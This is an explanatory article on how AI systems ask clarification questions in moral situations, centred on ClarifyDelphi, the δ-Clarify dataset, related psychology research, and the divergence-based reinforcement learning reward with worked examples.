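# Clarification Questions in Social and Moral Situations: How AI Systems Ask for Missing Context

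## Why moral judgments depend on missing context

Offering someone a cup of coffee is polite if that person is a colleague and irresponsible if they are a toddler. The description "offering someone a cup of coffee" fits both cases, so anyone judging the act from that description alone has to assume who received the offer. Most people assume it was an adult, without noticing that they have done so, and see nothing wrong with the act.

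*ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to set out a task for AI systems. A user gives the system a situation, which is a short description of an act or conflict, and wants a judgment or advice on it. Before answering, the system asks the user a clarification question to get a missing fact. Any short description leaves out many facts, and the task is to ask for the one that matters most to the judgment. For the coffee, "Who did you offer it to?" is a good question, while "When did you offer it?" is a weak one because hardly any answer about the time would change anyone's mind.

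The default judgment is the one people would give of a situation before hearing any further context, and it serves as the baseline for measuring change. Pyatkin and colleagues classify it as bad, ok or good. Adding the user's answer to the original description makes an updated situation, which people may judge differently. A question is worth asking when its possible answers would move the judgment in different directions, and the researchers trained their own system, ClarifyDelphi, by this standard.

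### Defeasible inference

A missing fact can matter this much because everyday judgments are defeasible, which means new information can overturn them even when nobody reasoned badly. In the textbook example, someone who hears that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety flies, then withdraws the inference on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. Classical logic does not allow this, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more premises are added.

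*Thinking Like a Skeptic* (Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020) defines defeasibility in a way that ordinary readers can apply to ordinary sentences. For example, the premise "the drinking glass fell" makes the hypothesis "the glass broke" plausible. The hypothesis is defeasible if some further sentence, consistent with the premise, would lead a human reader to find it less likely to be true. Such a sentence is called a weakener, and "the glass fell onto a pile of laundry" is one. A strengthener, such as "the glass fell onto a stone floor", leads the reader to find the hypothesis more likely.

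For social norms, the researchers dropped the premise and treated the norm itself as the hypothesis. For example, "They have asked you to chip in" strengthens the norm that you should help your family with funeral expenses, while "You are not financially stable to help out" weakens it. They collected such pairs by asking crowdworkers to continue each norm twice, once from "especially if" and once from "unless". The same method works for the coffee example. It is nice to offer someone coffee, especially if they are a colleague, unless they are a toddler.

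The definition of a weakener is loose. The phrase "less likely to be true" suits a claim about a broken glass better than one about a duty, and a weakener need not reverse a judgment. Being short of money may only reduce what a person owes towards the funeral, while the detail about the toddler turns a good act into a bad one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes a related distinction drawn by the philosopher John Pollock. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to believe the opposite of the conclusion, while an undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt that the usual link between evidence and conclusion holds in this case. Both count as weakeners. The detail about the toddler is a rebutting defeater because it gives an adviser a reason to call the act bad. Learning that the offer of coffee was a line in a play would be an undercutting defeater, because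 it would remove support for the original verdict without supporting the opposite one.

People agree fairly well on whether a given fact strengthens or weakens a norm. Rudinger and colleagues collected about 49,000 strengtheners and 46,000 weakeners for some 9,900 norms. Other workers classified 90% of the strengtheners and 85% of the weakeners as their writers had intended. A language model of the time could sort the two kinds almost as accurately as people did (86% against 88%), but models were much worse at writing new ones. Human judges accepted 68% of the best model's attempts, against 87% of those written by people. The models and these figures are long out of date, but the gap is relevant to clarification questions because an adviser deciding what to ask has to think of facts that nobody has mentioned, as well as judge the facts it is given.

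### When people think a rule may be broken

Cognitive scientists have studied the same flexibility in humans, mostly using the example of queues. "No cutting in line" is one of the simplest social rules, but people often grant exceptions to it.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, asked 301 people about 25 reasons for skipping a line at a deli, an airport or a bathroom. At the deli, for example, one customer has dropped a soup spoon and wants another, one wants to buy a second soda, and one is diabetic and urgently needs sugar. Acceptance came in degrees across the scenarios, which neither a bare rule against cutting nor a patched one would produce. The bare rule would reject every case, and a patched rule, such as "you may cut if you don't want the main thing the line is for", would split the cases cleanly into two groups. The rating that best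 tracked participants' verdicts was how well things would go if everyone in that situation cut in.

Half the participants rated the effects of each act on the people in line before giving their verdicts, and half rated them afterwards. The verdicts did not differ significantly between the two groups in any of the 25 scenarios. Thinking harder about the same facts apparently changed little, which modestly supports the idea that a clarification question affects judgment through the new fact in the answer, though the study was not designed to test it.

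Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2022), in *Flexibility in Moral Cognition*, argue that people know a rule's purpose as well as its wording. Stealing is wrong, but taking a napkin from a café for a bloody nose is probably fine, while taking the whole stack is not. To test this, they showed 58 people clips of a video game in which eight characters queue for water. When there was a single well and the line kept things fair, participants accepted a character leaving the line in 28% of trials. When there was enough water for everyone to reach at once, they accepted the same move in 89%. The total delay caused by the move did not explain the difference. A one-sentence report that "a character left the line and went straight to the water" would omit the layout of the wells, which participants' judgments depended on.

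Other judgments depend on what somebody else would agree to. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *When rules are over-ruled*, describe an employee who must hand in a progress report by 5pm on Friday. Lateness seems forgivable if the employee spent the day helping the supervisor through a crisis, but much less so if the supervisor has been complaining about slow work. They propose that people judge the breach through virtual bargaining, which means imagining the affected parties discussing it and asking whether those parties would accept it. The judgment is therefore unclear when people can't tell what the parties would agree to.

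Together, the studies suggest that a fixed checklist of questions is unlikely to work well, because the fact to ask for varies from case to case. In one case it is the number of wells, and in another it is the supervisor's mood.

### The datasets and Delphi

Much of the research on clarification questions draws on the same few resources, and their origins affect what the results can mean.

Social-Chem-101 is a collection of 292,000 short statements of social norms, each pairing an action with a judgment of it, that crowdworkers wrote in response to everyday situations. In *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) give the example "It's dangerous to set a fire" and point out that the judgment easily changes with context, since a fire at a barbecue is more acceptable than one lit for revenge. An entry like this is in effect a default judgment, recorded without the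 situation that prompted it.

Many of those stories come from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people post a first-person account of a conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. Commenters reply with a verdict for or against the poster, or for or against everyone involved. They can also ask for clarification by answering "info", which means the post leaves out something they need to know. The posts are slanted, since the only account comes from the person who wants to be cleared.

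The Commonsense Norm Bank is larger, with 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, about 1.5 million of them from Social-Chem-101. Pyatkin and colleagues list four other sources: ETHICS, Moral Stories, the Social Bias Inference Corpus and Scruples. The list that the Norm Bank's creators published in 2025 omits Scruples, whose dilemmas involve choosing the less ethical of two actions.

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington trained the Delphi model on the Norm Bank. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes how Delphi takes a description of an act and returns a short phrase such as "it's rude". Delphi also assigns probabilities to three classes (bad, ok and good), and later work on clarification relies on these probabilities. Delphi's output changes with the wording. It labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear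 to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

In the journal version of the work, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report that Delphi matched crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of unseen Norm Bank examples, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, by then an older general-purpose model. Delphi had the advantage of training on the same kind of data. They also wrote 259 situations of varying complexity to test the effect of added context. When a detail made people's judgments more or less favorable, Delphi's judgment always shifted in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases it also matched the size of the shift. Delphi can still miss the significance of a stated detail. For example, it responds "it is normal" to eating with the left hand in India, where the habit is considered unclean.

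### The dispute over machine verdicts

Delphi went online in October 2021 and drew ridicule almost at once. Visitors soon got it to make racist and sexist statements, according to the Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. Within days the site added a disclaimer, and then terms that users had to accept before asking anything.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argued that the problem with models like Delphi goes beyond bad outputs, and called any such model "unsafe at any accuracy". One of their reasons is that Delphi receives a snippet of text rather than a situation, and the snippet may omit details that matter to the judgment. They cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. They also doubt that anyone can determine in advance which context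 a given moral decision requires.

The rest of the objection would hold even if the context were complete. When a machine outputs "it's wrong", the user gets a judgment about how things ought to be, whatever its makers intended, rather than a description of what most people in some population think, as a survey would give. Averaging makes this worse. A crowd's mean guess at the weight of an ox comes out close because the ox has a weight, but a majority view on a moral question can simply be a prejudice, such as the hostility towards Roma people in parts of Europe that Talat and colleagues point to. Finally, people revise their morals by arguing, and a user cannot argue with a verdict that no particular person holds or answers for.

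Delphi's makers have consistently defended it as a descriptive model of what people think. In the journal version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues say that they released the Norm Bank without necessarily endorsing its judgments, and that these come primarily from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. They base their approach on John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for patterns in many people's judgments of particular cases, and who later held that ethics must "work from both ends", with principles of justice correcting what the patterns get wrong. They concede that Delphi works only from people's judgments. When they tested the model on some 8,000 statements of basic human rights, each about a particular group of people, it failed to affirm 1.3%, and its failure rate was among the highest for poor and homeless people. Extra training on judgments about social justice cut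 the overall rate to 0.7%.

This partly answers the complaint about averaging by identifying the problem and starting to fix it. It does much less about the verdicts, because a user who reads "it's wrong" isn't told whose opinion that is. The complaint about context also stands. The researchers had already written the relevant details into their 259 test situations, so the tests show how Delphi handles a fact it is given, but not whether it would detect a missing one. As built, Delphi returns a judgment either way.

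Asking the user is the natural remedy, and it helps when a snippet contains too little detail. But the answer is still text from the same person, and choosing a question requires deciding which context is relevant, which Talat and colleagues doubt can be known beforehand.

### Facts, values and the other side

"Missing context" covers at least three different things, and the late progress report has room for all of them.

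The simplest kind of missing context is a fact about the situation, such as whether there was a crisis on Friday, or whether the supervisor is away and the report therefore goes to someone more senior. The user usually knows the answer, and whether it is true doesn't depend on who gives it. The coffee question is about this kind of fact, as are most of the examples above.

A system may also need to know the user's own values. Suppose the employee asks, "Should I stay late to finish it?" Talat and colleagues note that "should" can refer to a person's desires, their goals or the rules, and that the question is ethical only in the sense that concerns rules. Two employees in the same situation might also weigh a promise to a supervisor against an evening with their children differently, and more detail about the deadline would not settle that. The system would have to ask about the values themselves.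 The user is the authority on those, so an answer can be vague or inconsistent but can hardly be false in the way a wrong date is.

The other party's account is also missing. If virtual bargaining is right, whether the lateness is acceptable depends partly on what the supervisor would agree to. The employee can only guess at that, and has an interest in guessing in their own favor. Every post on r/AmItheAsshole has the same gap. More detail from the user will not close it, and may widen it if the detail is one-sided. Pyatkin and colleagues observed that ClarifyDelphi rarely asks how things look to the person affected. In one case where it did, the user had asked a friend whether an outfit suited an event, and the system asked the user, rather than the friend, what the friend thought of the outfit.

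## What people ask before they judge: the δ-Clarify questions

ClarifyDelphi may rarely ask how the person affected sees the situation, but its makers gave the people who wrote its training data that kind of question as an example of a good one. For the situation "I married my sister's friend", the example was "What does your sister think about this?" The marriage seems fine if she is ok with it, but may not if she is very upset.

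Pyatkin and colleagues put this example in the instructions for δ-Clarify, a dataset they built because they knew of no existing collection of clarification questions about social and moral situations. Crowdworkers wrote the questions in one part of the dataset, and these questions train the system to ask its own. The language model GPT-3 wrote the questions in the other part to fit existing answers, and these mostly train the answer simulator, a model that generates possible user replies.

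### Advising an imagined colleague

For the human part of δ-Clarify, the researchers took 6,425 situations from Social-Chem-101 and the Commonsense Norm Bank. They showed each situation to five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and collected about 32,000 questions. The workers were asked to imagine that a friend or colleague had come to them with the situation and that they had to decide whether it was ok. They then wrote a question that would help them give better advice. The most important requirement in the instructions was that the answer might change the worker's judgment.

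The instructions steer workers towards facts that bear on whether the act is acceptable, rather than facts they may simply be curious about, such as the salary for a colleague's new job. δ-Clarify therefore records what people ask when they are looking for a fact that could change their verdict. It can't show how often they would look for one unprompted.

To prevent leading questions, the instructions discouraged yes/no questions, though workers could write one if they couldn't think of another question. If someone mentions only offering a cup of coffee, "Do you intend to give it to a kid?" implies suspicion, while "Who did you offer it to?" can bring out the same fact without accusing them. The instructions also ruled out judgmental questions, advice phrased as a question, and questions that assume something the situation doesn't mention. For "wanting a pet", the bad example was "Did you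 consider a plant instead?" and the good one was "How much time do you have to take care of a pet?"

These rules are hard to follow all at once, and even an example in the instructions doesn't follow them all. For "sleeping with someone's partner", the example of a bad question is "Is that a moral thing to do?", which hands the judgment back to the user. The recommended question is "Is the person you are sleeping with in an open relationship?" That is a yes/no question, and it names the fact most likely to excuse the act, so a user who wants approval can see which answer to give. An open question, such as "What have they agreed with their partner?", would make that answer less obvious.

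According to the instructions for workers, no plausible answer would change anyone's mind about some situations, such as "trying to poison your child". In such cases, workers wrote the best question they could and ticked a box to indicate that it had been very hard. An AI adviser also needs a way to recognize such cases, because asking for more context would be an odd response to an attempted poisoning.

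### How much the questions varied

Two or more of the five workers asked exactly the same question in only 10% of situations, and all five began with the same wh-word, such as "what" or "why", in only 8%. Pyatkin and colleagues take this to mean that a situation can have more than one good clarification question.

That is probably right, but differences in wording exaggerate it. For "tipping people decently", the workers asked:

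- What did they do for you?
- Can you afford to tip?
- Was the service good?
- Did the people perform the service adequately?
- Do you always tip people well regardless of the service quality?

Every question starts with a different word, but the researchers point out that the last three all concern the quality of the service. The five workers therefore asked for about three different facts. Four of the five questions can be answered yes or no, so the workers did not follow the instruction to avoid such questions very closely here, although these questions were less common in the dataset as a whole.

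The other published example is "Jeff ignores the comment and laughs about it with his boss". Four workers wrote "What was the comment?" and the fifth asked who had made it. The missing fact is clear from the wording, because "the comment" refers to something the reader has never heard. The tipping example has no such clue, so the workers had to think about what tipping depends on. Perhaps people agree more on what to ask when the wording shows what is missing, though two examples are thin evidence. If so, a system could learn to ask about the comment just by spotting a vague noun, but it would need some knowledge of the custom to ask the tipping questions.

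The variety also comes from a fairly small group of 145 workers, whom the researchers vetted through a paid qualification round. The group wrote the questions and did the later evaluation tasks for about $15 an hour. If all of them wrote questions, each wrote more than 200 on average.

### Questions written to fit known answers

For the machine-made part, the researchers started with the strengtheners and weakeners that Rudinger and colleagues had collected for social norms, and treated each one as the answer to a missing question. For example, "Your child is in danger" strengthens the norm that it is good to protect your kids, and it would also answer the question "What are you protecting your child from?" The researchers showed GPT-3 five such examples and had it write questions for the rest. This produced about 80,000 records, each with a situation, a question, an answer and a label for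 whether the answer strengthens or weakens the default judgment.

A question that fits a strengthener may have no answer that weakens the judgment. Defeasible questions have both strengthening and weakening answers. To find them, the researchers looked for cases where GPT-3 had written the same question for a strengthener and a weakener of the same situation. This happened at least once in 53% of situations. For "Your kids should be your number one priority", GPT-3 wrote "What are your kids' ages?" for both the strengthener "Your children are toddlers" and the weakener "They are adult children".

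These shared questions began with "why" more often than with any other word. Pyatkin and colleagues suggest that why-questions are the easiest to imagine both kinds of answer to, which makes sense, since most acts can have good or bad motives. But "why?" is also so general that almost any extra fact can answer it, so a model that has to invent questions for two unrelated facts may write "why" both times. There were also many chances for repeats, because the original dataset has nearly ten strengtheners and weakeners per norm. The count alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but the researchers also had people rate plain why-questions against those of their trained system.

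### What people ask before blaming someone

Psychology offers another reason to expect "why" questions. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) proposes a Path Model of Blame, in which people look for facts in a set order before they blame anyone. When they notice that something bad has happened, they first ask whether a person caused it, and then whether that person did it on purpose. If so, they ask about the person's reasons, and if not, they ask whether the person should and could have prevented it.

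Guglielmo and Malle tested the order in two types of experiment, both using short descriptions of bad events. In one, participants could ask any questions to work out who or what was to blame, without hints about the kinds of information available. The researchers then sorted the questions into categories. In the other, the researchers offered particular kinds of information, and participants accepted or declined each one.

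People mostly asked about the cause when they knew only that something bad had happened, about intention when they knew that someone had caused it, and about reasons when they knew that the act was intentional. After unintentional events, they often asked whether the person could have prevented the harm, but they also asked about background details and other people's involvement, so their questions followed the order less closely. When participants were offered information, they were quickest and most likely to accept the kind that the model predicts, even when they had only two seconds to decide. *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2020), a review of the field, cites a 2017 article by the pair for the same order. The evidence is consistent, though it comes largely from the researchers who proposed the model.

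The wording of many situations in δ-Clarify already answers the early questions. "Stealing money from your parents" identifies who did it and implies that it was deliberate. *Moral judgment as information processing* (Guglielmo, 2015) makes the same point by comparing "Smith was dead" with "Smith was murdered". The second sentence establishes cause and intention, leaving only the motive to ask about. If the Path Model is right, an adviser who hears about the stolen money should go straight to asking why. Why-questions would then be useful regardless of GPT-3's tendencies.

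The Path Model fits the Jeff and tipping examples less well because it starts only after someone has noticed a violation. The workers who asked "What was the comment?" were still finding out whether Jeff had done anything wrong, not asking about causes or motives. Tipping people decently isn't a violation at all. Clarification questions often have to establish what kind of act the user is describing, which comes before the steps these experiments covered.

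Some psychologists also doubt that people gather the facts first. Alicke argued in 2000 that people react negatively to a bad event at once, then interpret its causes and motives to support that reaction. Guglielmo observes that, on this view, people would rarely look for more information about motives once an event was bad enough, unless they had to justify their blame. The question experiments are only modest evidence against this, because participants were encouraged to ask: they were trying to work out who was to blame and could easily get information. The δ-Clarify workers had even less choice, since their job was to write questions. If Alicke is partly right, the ban on judgmental questions would remove bias from a question's wording but not from the choice of what to ask about.

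There is better evidence that people use an answer once they have it. For example, Monroe and Malle told participants that "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most people take to be an accident, and asked how much blame Eric deserved. They then added a fact. Participants were slower to revise their judgment when the fact was Eric's reason, which implies that he meant to do it, than when it concerned whether he could have prevented it. But they did revise it, and Malle's later review reports no discernible tendency to stay close to the initial judgment. This supports the assumption behind clarification questions that a relevant answer will change a default judgment.

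### Blame, advice and the person involved

Malle's review separates blame from norm judgments, which concern whether an act is permitted or required and usually come before anyone has acted. An adviser is often making a norm judgment rather than assigning blame. People rarely consider the person's reasons when making norm judgments, but blame depends heavily on them. Both can also differ from judgments of wrongness. In one experiment, participants read about a runaway train that would kill several people unless someone switched it to a track where it would kill one. Of those asked whether switching was permissible, 65% said yes. Other participants were told that the person had switched the train, and 49% called it wrong, more than the roughly 35% expected if "wrong" simply meant "not permissible".

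δ-Clarify puts all of these under "ok or not ok". Someone who wants a pet has done nothing yet, and their motive matters less than whether they have time to look after it. Someone who has stolen from their parents has already acted, and "why" is an obvious thing to ask. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, similarly argue that the weight people give to intentions and beliefs varies with the type of judgment, and with the costs and benefits of the situation. A rule such as "always ask about the motive" would therefore suit some of the dataset's situations and miss the point of others.

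The information people seek also depends on who acted. *People are curious about immoral and morally ambiguous others* (2023) reports that people prefer to learn about the motives of someone they consider immoral. In *Motivated Interpretations of Deceptive Information*, Vainapel, Shani and Shalvi (2021) told participants that a partner could have lied to earn more at their expense. Participants were less likely to look for information that might justify the lie when the partner was a friend than when the partner was a stranger. The δ-Clarify workers also imagined a friend or colleague, but one who wanted advice and had not harmed them, so the result may not apply to them. It does suggest that their questions could depend on whom they imagined.

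In *Curiosity is linked to information seeking in the moral domain*, Acierno, Liang and colleagues (2025) showed 525 people in the United States descriptions of acts by prominent people, each with one good and one bad outcome. Participants could then click on up to 100 avatars, each revealing one other person's judgment of the act. They clicked on more avatars when they were curious about other people's views or unsure what most Americans would think, and on fewer when the act seemed morally good to them.

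These participants sampled other people's verdicts rather than facts about the act, so the comparison with clarification questions is loose. If the same pattern holds for facts, people will ask least about situations that seem fine at first. For example, offering someone a cup of coffee seems fine, so people wouldn't ask who it was for and would miss that it was for a toddler. An AI system that asks anyway could be most useful in these situations.

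### What a US sample leaves out

The researchers limited the task to workers in the United States, ran it in English and collected no demographic information. They acknowledge that the data therefore reflect Western, particularly American, views about which facts matter. The machine-generated part of the data does not correct this, because most of the workers who wrote the strengtheners and weakeners it is based on were also in the United States.

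The tipping example shows how this can limit the questions as well as the answers. All five workers assumed the user was somewhere people tip. None of them asked "What country are you in?", which would be the most useful question if the user were somewhere staff find tips insulting. People are unlikely to ask about something that hardly varies where they live. Workers from other countries would probably ask questions that American workers wouldn't think of, however many were added.

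Some types of question may be useful in more cultures than others. Malle and co-authors cite studies with non-Western samples in which people also blame intentional violations more than unintentional ones, and they note that legal systems in the United States, Europe, Islamic cultures and China all consider intention when grading crimes. "Did you mean to?" is therefore probably worth asking almost anywhere. But which reasons justify an act depends partly on a community's norms, so the same answer to "why", perhaps "My father told me to", could excuse someone in one place and make things worse in another.

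Even within the United States, religious and secular workers, or older and younger ones, may well have asked about different things, but nobody can check this without demographic data.

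## Training ClarifyDelphi to ask questions that could change the judgment

ClarifyDelphi's training begins with copying the clarification questions in δ-Clarify. That dataset includes questions from five workers about each situation, all treated as equally good, and doesn't mark the one whose answer would do most to change a judgment. Pyatkin and colleagues therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own questions, receives a score for each, and gradually shifts towards the kind that scores well.

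During this stage, a second model, rather than a person, generates two opposing answers to each question. A third model works each answer into the description of the situation, and Delphi judges both new descriptions. The question scores high when the two judgments are far apart. Training this way needs no further human data, but every part of the score comes from a model that can be wrong.

### The starting model

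The question generator is based on T5-large, a Google language model with 770 million parameters, which is small by today's standards. The researchers fine-tuned it on the crowdworkers' questions so that, given a situation, it produces a question people would likely ask.

The quality of this starting model matters because reinforcement learning can only reward questions the model writes. To find out how much human data it needs, the researchers trained starting models on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the δ-Clarify training data, and another on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. After putting each through reinforcement learning, they checked, among other things, how many of its questions asked for information missing from the situation. The SQuAD version did worst, which is unsurprising because SQuAD questions are about passages that contain the answer. More δ-Clarify data helped up to 75%,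 or about 5,000 situations, but hardly at all after that. More questions from similar workers would probably add little, but the experiment doesn't show whether questions from other countries would help.

### Imagining two answers

The answer simulator is another T5-large model. It takes the situation with its default judgment, the question, and an instruction to write either a weakener or a strengthener. In the paper's example, the simulator is given the judgment "It's bad to be a snitch", the question "Why would being a snitch be beneficial?" and an instruction to write a weakener, and it answers that it would save someone's life. The simulator runs once for each type to produce the pair of answers that the score depends on.

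About 77,000 of the simulator's training examples come from the machine-made part of δ-Clarify. For another 4,000 or so, the researchers asked GPT-3 for a "good" and a "bad" answer to the same question. In one example, someone is "learning how to take a joke" and the question asks what the joke was. The "good" answer was that it was lighthearted and between friends, and the "bad" one was that it was offensive. A "good" answer weakens the judgment when the default is "bad", so the researchers compared Delphi's judgments of each situation with and without the answer to decide whether to label it a strengthener or a weakener. Delphi's judgments therefore influenced the training data before Delphi was used to score questions.

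The simulator has to write an answer even when no sensible one of the requested type exists. For example, if it has to weaken the judgment that offering coffee is nice, and the question is "When did you offer it?", it might write "at midnight". This does little harm as long as Delphi's judgment barely changes with the hour, because the score then stays low.

Before scoring, a filter removes answers that add nothing to the situation or contradict it. The filter is an off-the-shelf model for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If the situation is "offering someone a cup of coffee", the filter should remove "I offered them a drink", which follows from it, and "I never offered anyone coffee", which contradicts it. It should keep "They were two years old", which does neither. The researchers replace each removed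 answer with a blank. If a question only elicits what the user has already said, both answers should end up blank, leaving two identical descriptions and no divergence.

Writing weakeners and strengtheners is the task at which Rudinger and colleagues found earlier models well behind people. Those models worked from the norm alone, whereas the simulator also has a question to answer. Pyatkin and colleagues ran it on the same test set of social norms and compared the scores:

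| Model | BLEU | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|
| T5-large, without a question | 4.22 | 14.94 |
| GPT2-XL, without a question | 12.16 | 18.77 |
| Answer simulator (T5-large, with a question) | 14.18 | 34.65 |

BLEU and ROUGE both compare the model's text with text that people wrote. BLEU counts shared runs of up to four words, and the version of ROUGE used here finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. The simulator beat GPT2-XL, the best earlier system on this test, and more than tripled the BLEU score of an earlier model also built on T5-large. The researchers think the question works as a plan that sets the answer's topic before the model writes it.

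That is plausible, but the test is weak evidence that the simulated answers strengthen or weaken the judgment as intended. "Your children are toddlers" and "Your children are adults" share three of their four words, yet the first strengthens the norm that your kids should come first and the second weakens it. Word overlap barely reflects that difference. GPT-3 wrote the simulator's training questions with the answer in view, and such questions can reveal part of the answer's wording. If it also wrote the test questions, the gain would be less impressive. The researchers add that the simulator wrote the same answer for both types in only about 0.05% of cases, but two answers can differ in wording without shifting the judgment in different directions.

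### Fusing the answer into the situation

Delphi judges one description at a time, so each imagined answer has to be added to the description of the situation, a step called sentence fusion. The researchers had GPT-3 produce example sentences that each combined a situation, a question and an answer, then trained a smaller model to do the same.

In the published example, the situation is "refraining from doing something bad", the question is "When do you do something bad?" and the answer is "when I'm angry". The fused version is "refraining from doing something bad when you're angry", which reads smoothly but arguably changes the meaning. The person answering admits to behaving badly when angry, while the fused sentence could easily describe someone who keeps their temper. Delphi receives only the fused sentence, so no later step can catch such an error. Fusion gets worse over several turns,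 but the example suggests that one turn can be enough to change the meaning.

Delphi's output begins with a token (a word or part of a word) that stands for bad, ok or good. Jiang and colleagues call the middle class "discretionary", meaning that the choice is up to the individual. The researchers divide each token's probability by the sum of all three. Because the score uses all three probabilities rather than just the winning class, it can reflect an answer that weakens a judgment without reversing it.

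### Measuring how far apart the judgments are

The reward for a question is the divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

r = JSD(P_w || P_s)

Here r is the reward. P_w holds Delphi's probabilities for bad, ok and good after fusion with the weakener, and P_s holds the same three probabilities after fusion with the strengthener. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution lies from the midpoint between them and averages the two results:

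M = ½ (P_w + P_s)

JSD(P_w || P_s) = ½ KL(P_w || M) + ½ KL(P_s || M)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For each class, it takes the probability in the first distribution, multiplies it by the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and adds up the results:

KL(P || M) = Σ P(j) log₂ [P(j) / M(j)], where j runs over bad, ok and good

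With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is measured in bits. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap, for example when Delphi is certain that one version is bad and the other is good.

The following numbers are invented to show how the formula works with the coffee example. They are not Delphi's real output.

| Question | Imagined answer | Bad | Ok | Good |
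|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who did you offer the coffee to? | A toddler | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Who did you offer the coffee to? | A colleague | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| When did you offer it? | Late in the evening | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| When did you offer it? | In the morning | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

For the "who" question, the midpoint is (0.425, 0.20, 0.375). The toddler distribution is 0.522 bits from it:

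0.80 × log₂(0.80/0.425) + 0.15 × log₂(0.15/0.20) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.375) = 0.730 − 0.062 − 0.145 ≈ 0.522

The same sum for the colleague gives 0.556 bits. The average of the two, and so the reward, is about 0.54 bits.

For the "when" question, the midpoint of the two distributions is (0.075, 0.50, 0.425). Both are very close to it, so the reward is only about 0.007 bits. The reward for asking who received the coffee is about 75 times as large.

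If you flip a fair coin to choose between the toddler and the colleague, then tell a friend only the verdict drawn from Delphi's probabilities for that choice, the divergence is also the average amount of information the friend gets about how the coin landed. The reward is calculated as if both answers were equally likely, even though very few real users are giving coffee to toddlers.

The formula also ignores the order of the classes. Suppose one answer gives probabilities of (0.80, 0.18, 0.02) for bad, ok and good, and the other gives (0.18, 0.80, 0.02), so that the verdict moves from bad to ok. The divergence is about 0.31 bits. Swapping the ok and good probabilities in both answers makes the verdict move from bad to good but leaves the divergence unchanged. A question that separates ok from good can therefore receive the same reward as one that separates ok from bad, although someone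 asking for advice would usually care more about the second.

The divergence is the same in both directions, so a question still scores well if the intended weakener strengthens the judgment and the intended strengthener weakens it. This helps during training because Delphi supplies the default judgment that the simulator works from, and if that default is wrong, the two answers may trade places. However, two strengtheners can also produce a high score if one is much stronger than the other, in which case training treats the question as defeasible when it isn't.

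### From scores to better questions

Raw divergences are never negative, so every question would earn something, even a useless one. The researchers normalized them by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation:

r′ = (r − μ₀) / σ₀

Before reinforcement learning began, the researchers had the starting model write a question for every training situation, then calculated the mean and standard deviation of the scores. A positive r′ therefore means that a question scored above the starting model's average. The researchers' settings correspond to a mean of about 0.11 and a standard deviation of about 0.25. With these values, the invented score of 0.54 for the "who" question becomes roughly 1.7, and the 0.007 for the "when" question becomes roughly −0.4.

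The next step is to train the model to write more questions like the first and fewer like the second. This is difficult because the model writes a question one token at a time but gets its score only at the end. The researchers used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. PPO also trains a second model, called a value model, to estimate the final score from an unfinished question. If the final score is higher than the estimates, PPO makes the tokens in that question more probable. If it is lower, PPO makes them less probable. After enough examples, the model should learn to open with "who" when the situation says only "someone".

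PPO also limits how much the model can gain from a single update. It compares each token's probability before and after the update, and once the ratio moves outside a narrow band around 1, moving it further brings no extra benefit. This keeps one question that scored well by chance from having too large an effect.

A separate penalty applies to the whole of training. The further the model moves from the starting model that learned from people's questions, the more it loses:

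total reward = r′ − β × log [π(q | s) / π₀(q | s)]

Here π(q | s) is the probability that the current model gives question q in situation s, π₀(q | s) is the starting model's probability, and β is the weight of the penalty. On average, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models, this time over questions instead of judgments. With the researchers' weight of 0.15 and natural logarithms, a question that has become 100 times as probable loses about 0.7. The "who" question would drop from 1.7 to about 1.0 and still be well worth asking, but a question with only a slight advantage would not justify such a large change.

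The penalty is needed because the reward is an imperfect measure of a good question. The divergence formula doesn't require a question to be polite, grammatical or even sensible, so without the penalty the model could drift towards odd phrases that happen to produce extreme judgments from Delphi. The penalty keeps the model's questions readable by keeping them close to the ones crowdworkers wrote.

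It also discourages the model from asking questions the crowdworkers didn't ask, such as which country a tipper is in. During training, the model sampled each token only from the most probable ones, which together made up 60% of the probability. If "What country are you in?" starts out rare enough, the model may never generate it, so training can't reinforce it even though it would score well.

Training ran for 6,000 steps with 64 situations in each, so the model wrote about 384,000 questions and the simulator about twice as many answers. This took roughly two days on four graphics processors. Once trained, the question generator needs only a situation to produce a question. A real user then answers it instead of the simulator, and the system uses fusion and Delphi only to update the judgment.

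Training modestly improved the measure it targeted. On the test situations, the average divergence rose from 0.144 for the starting model to 0.191 for ClarifyDelphi, and the share of simulated answers that flipped Delphi's verdict rose from 21% to 25%.

The researchers also tried a more direct approach. For each situation, a model wrote questions from 14 different openings, and the system simulated answers to all of them and picked the question with the highest divergence. The chosen questions had an average divergence of 0.259 and flipped 33% of verdicts, but the system had to simulate 28 answers for every question it asked. This approach also gave the researchers their clearest sign of a problem with the reward.

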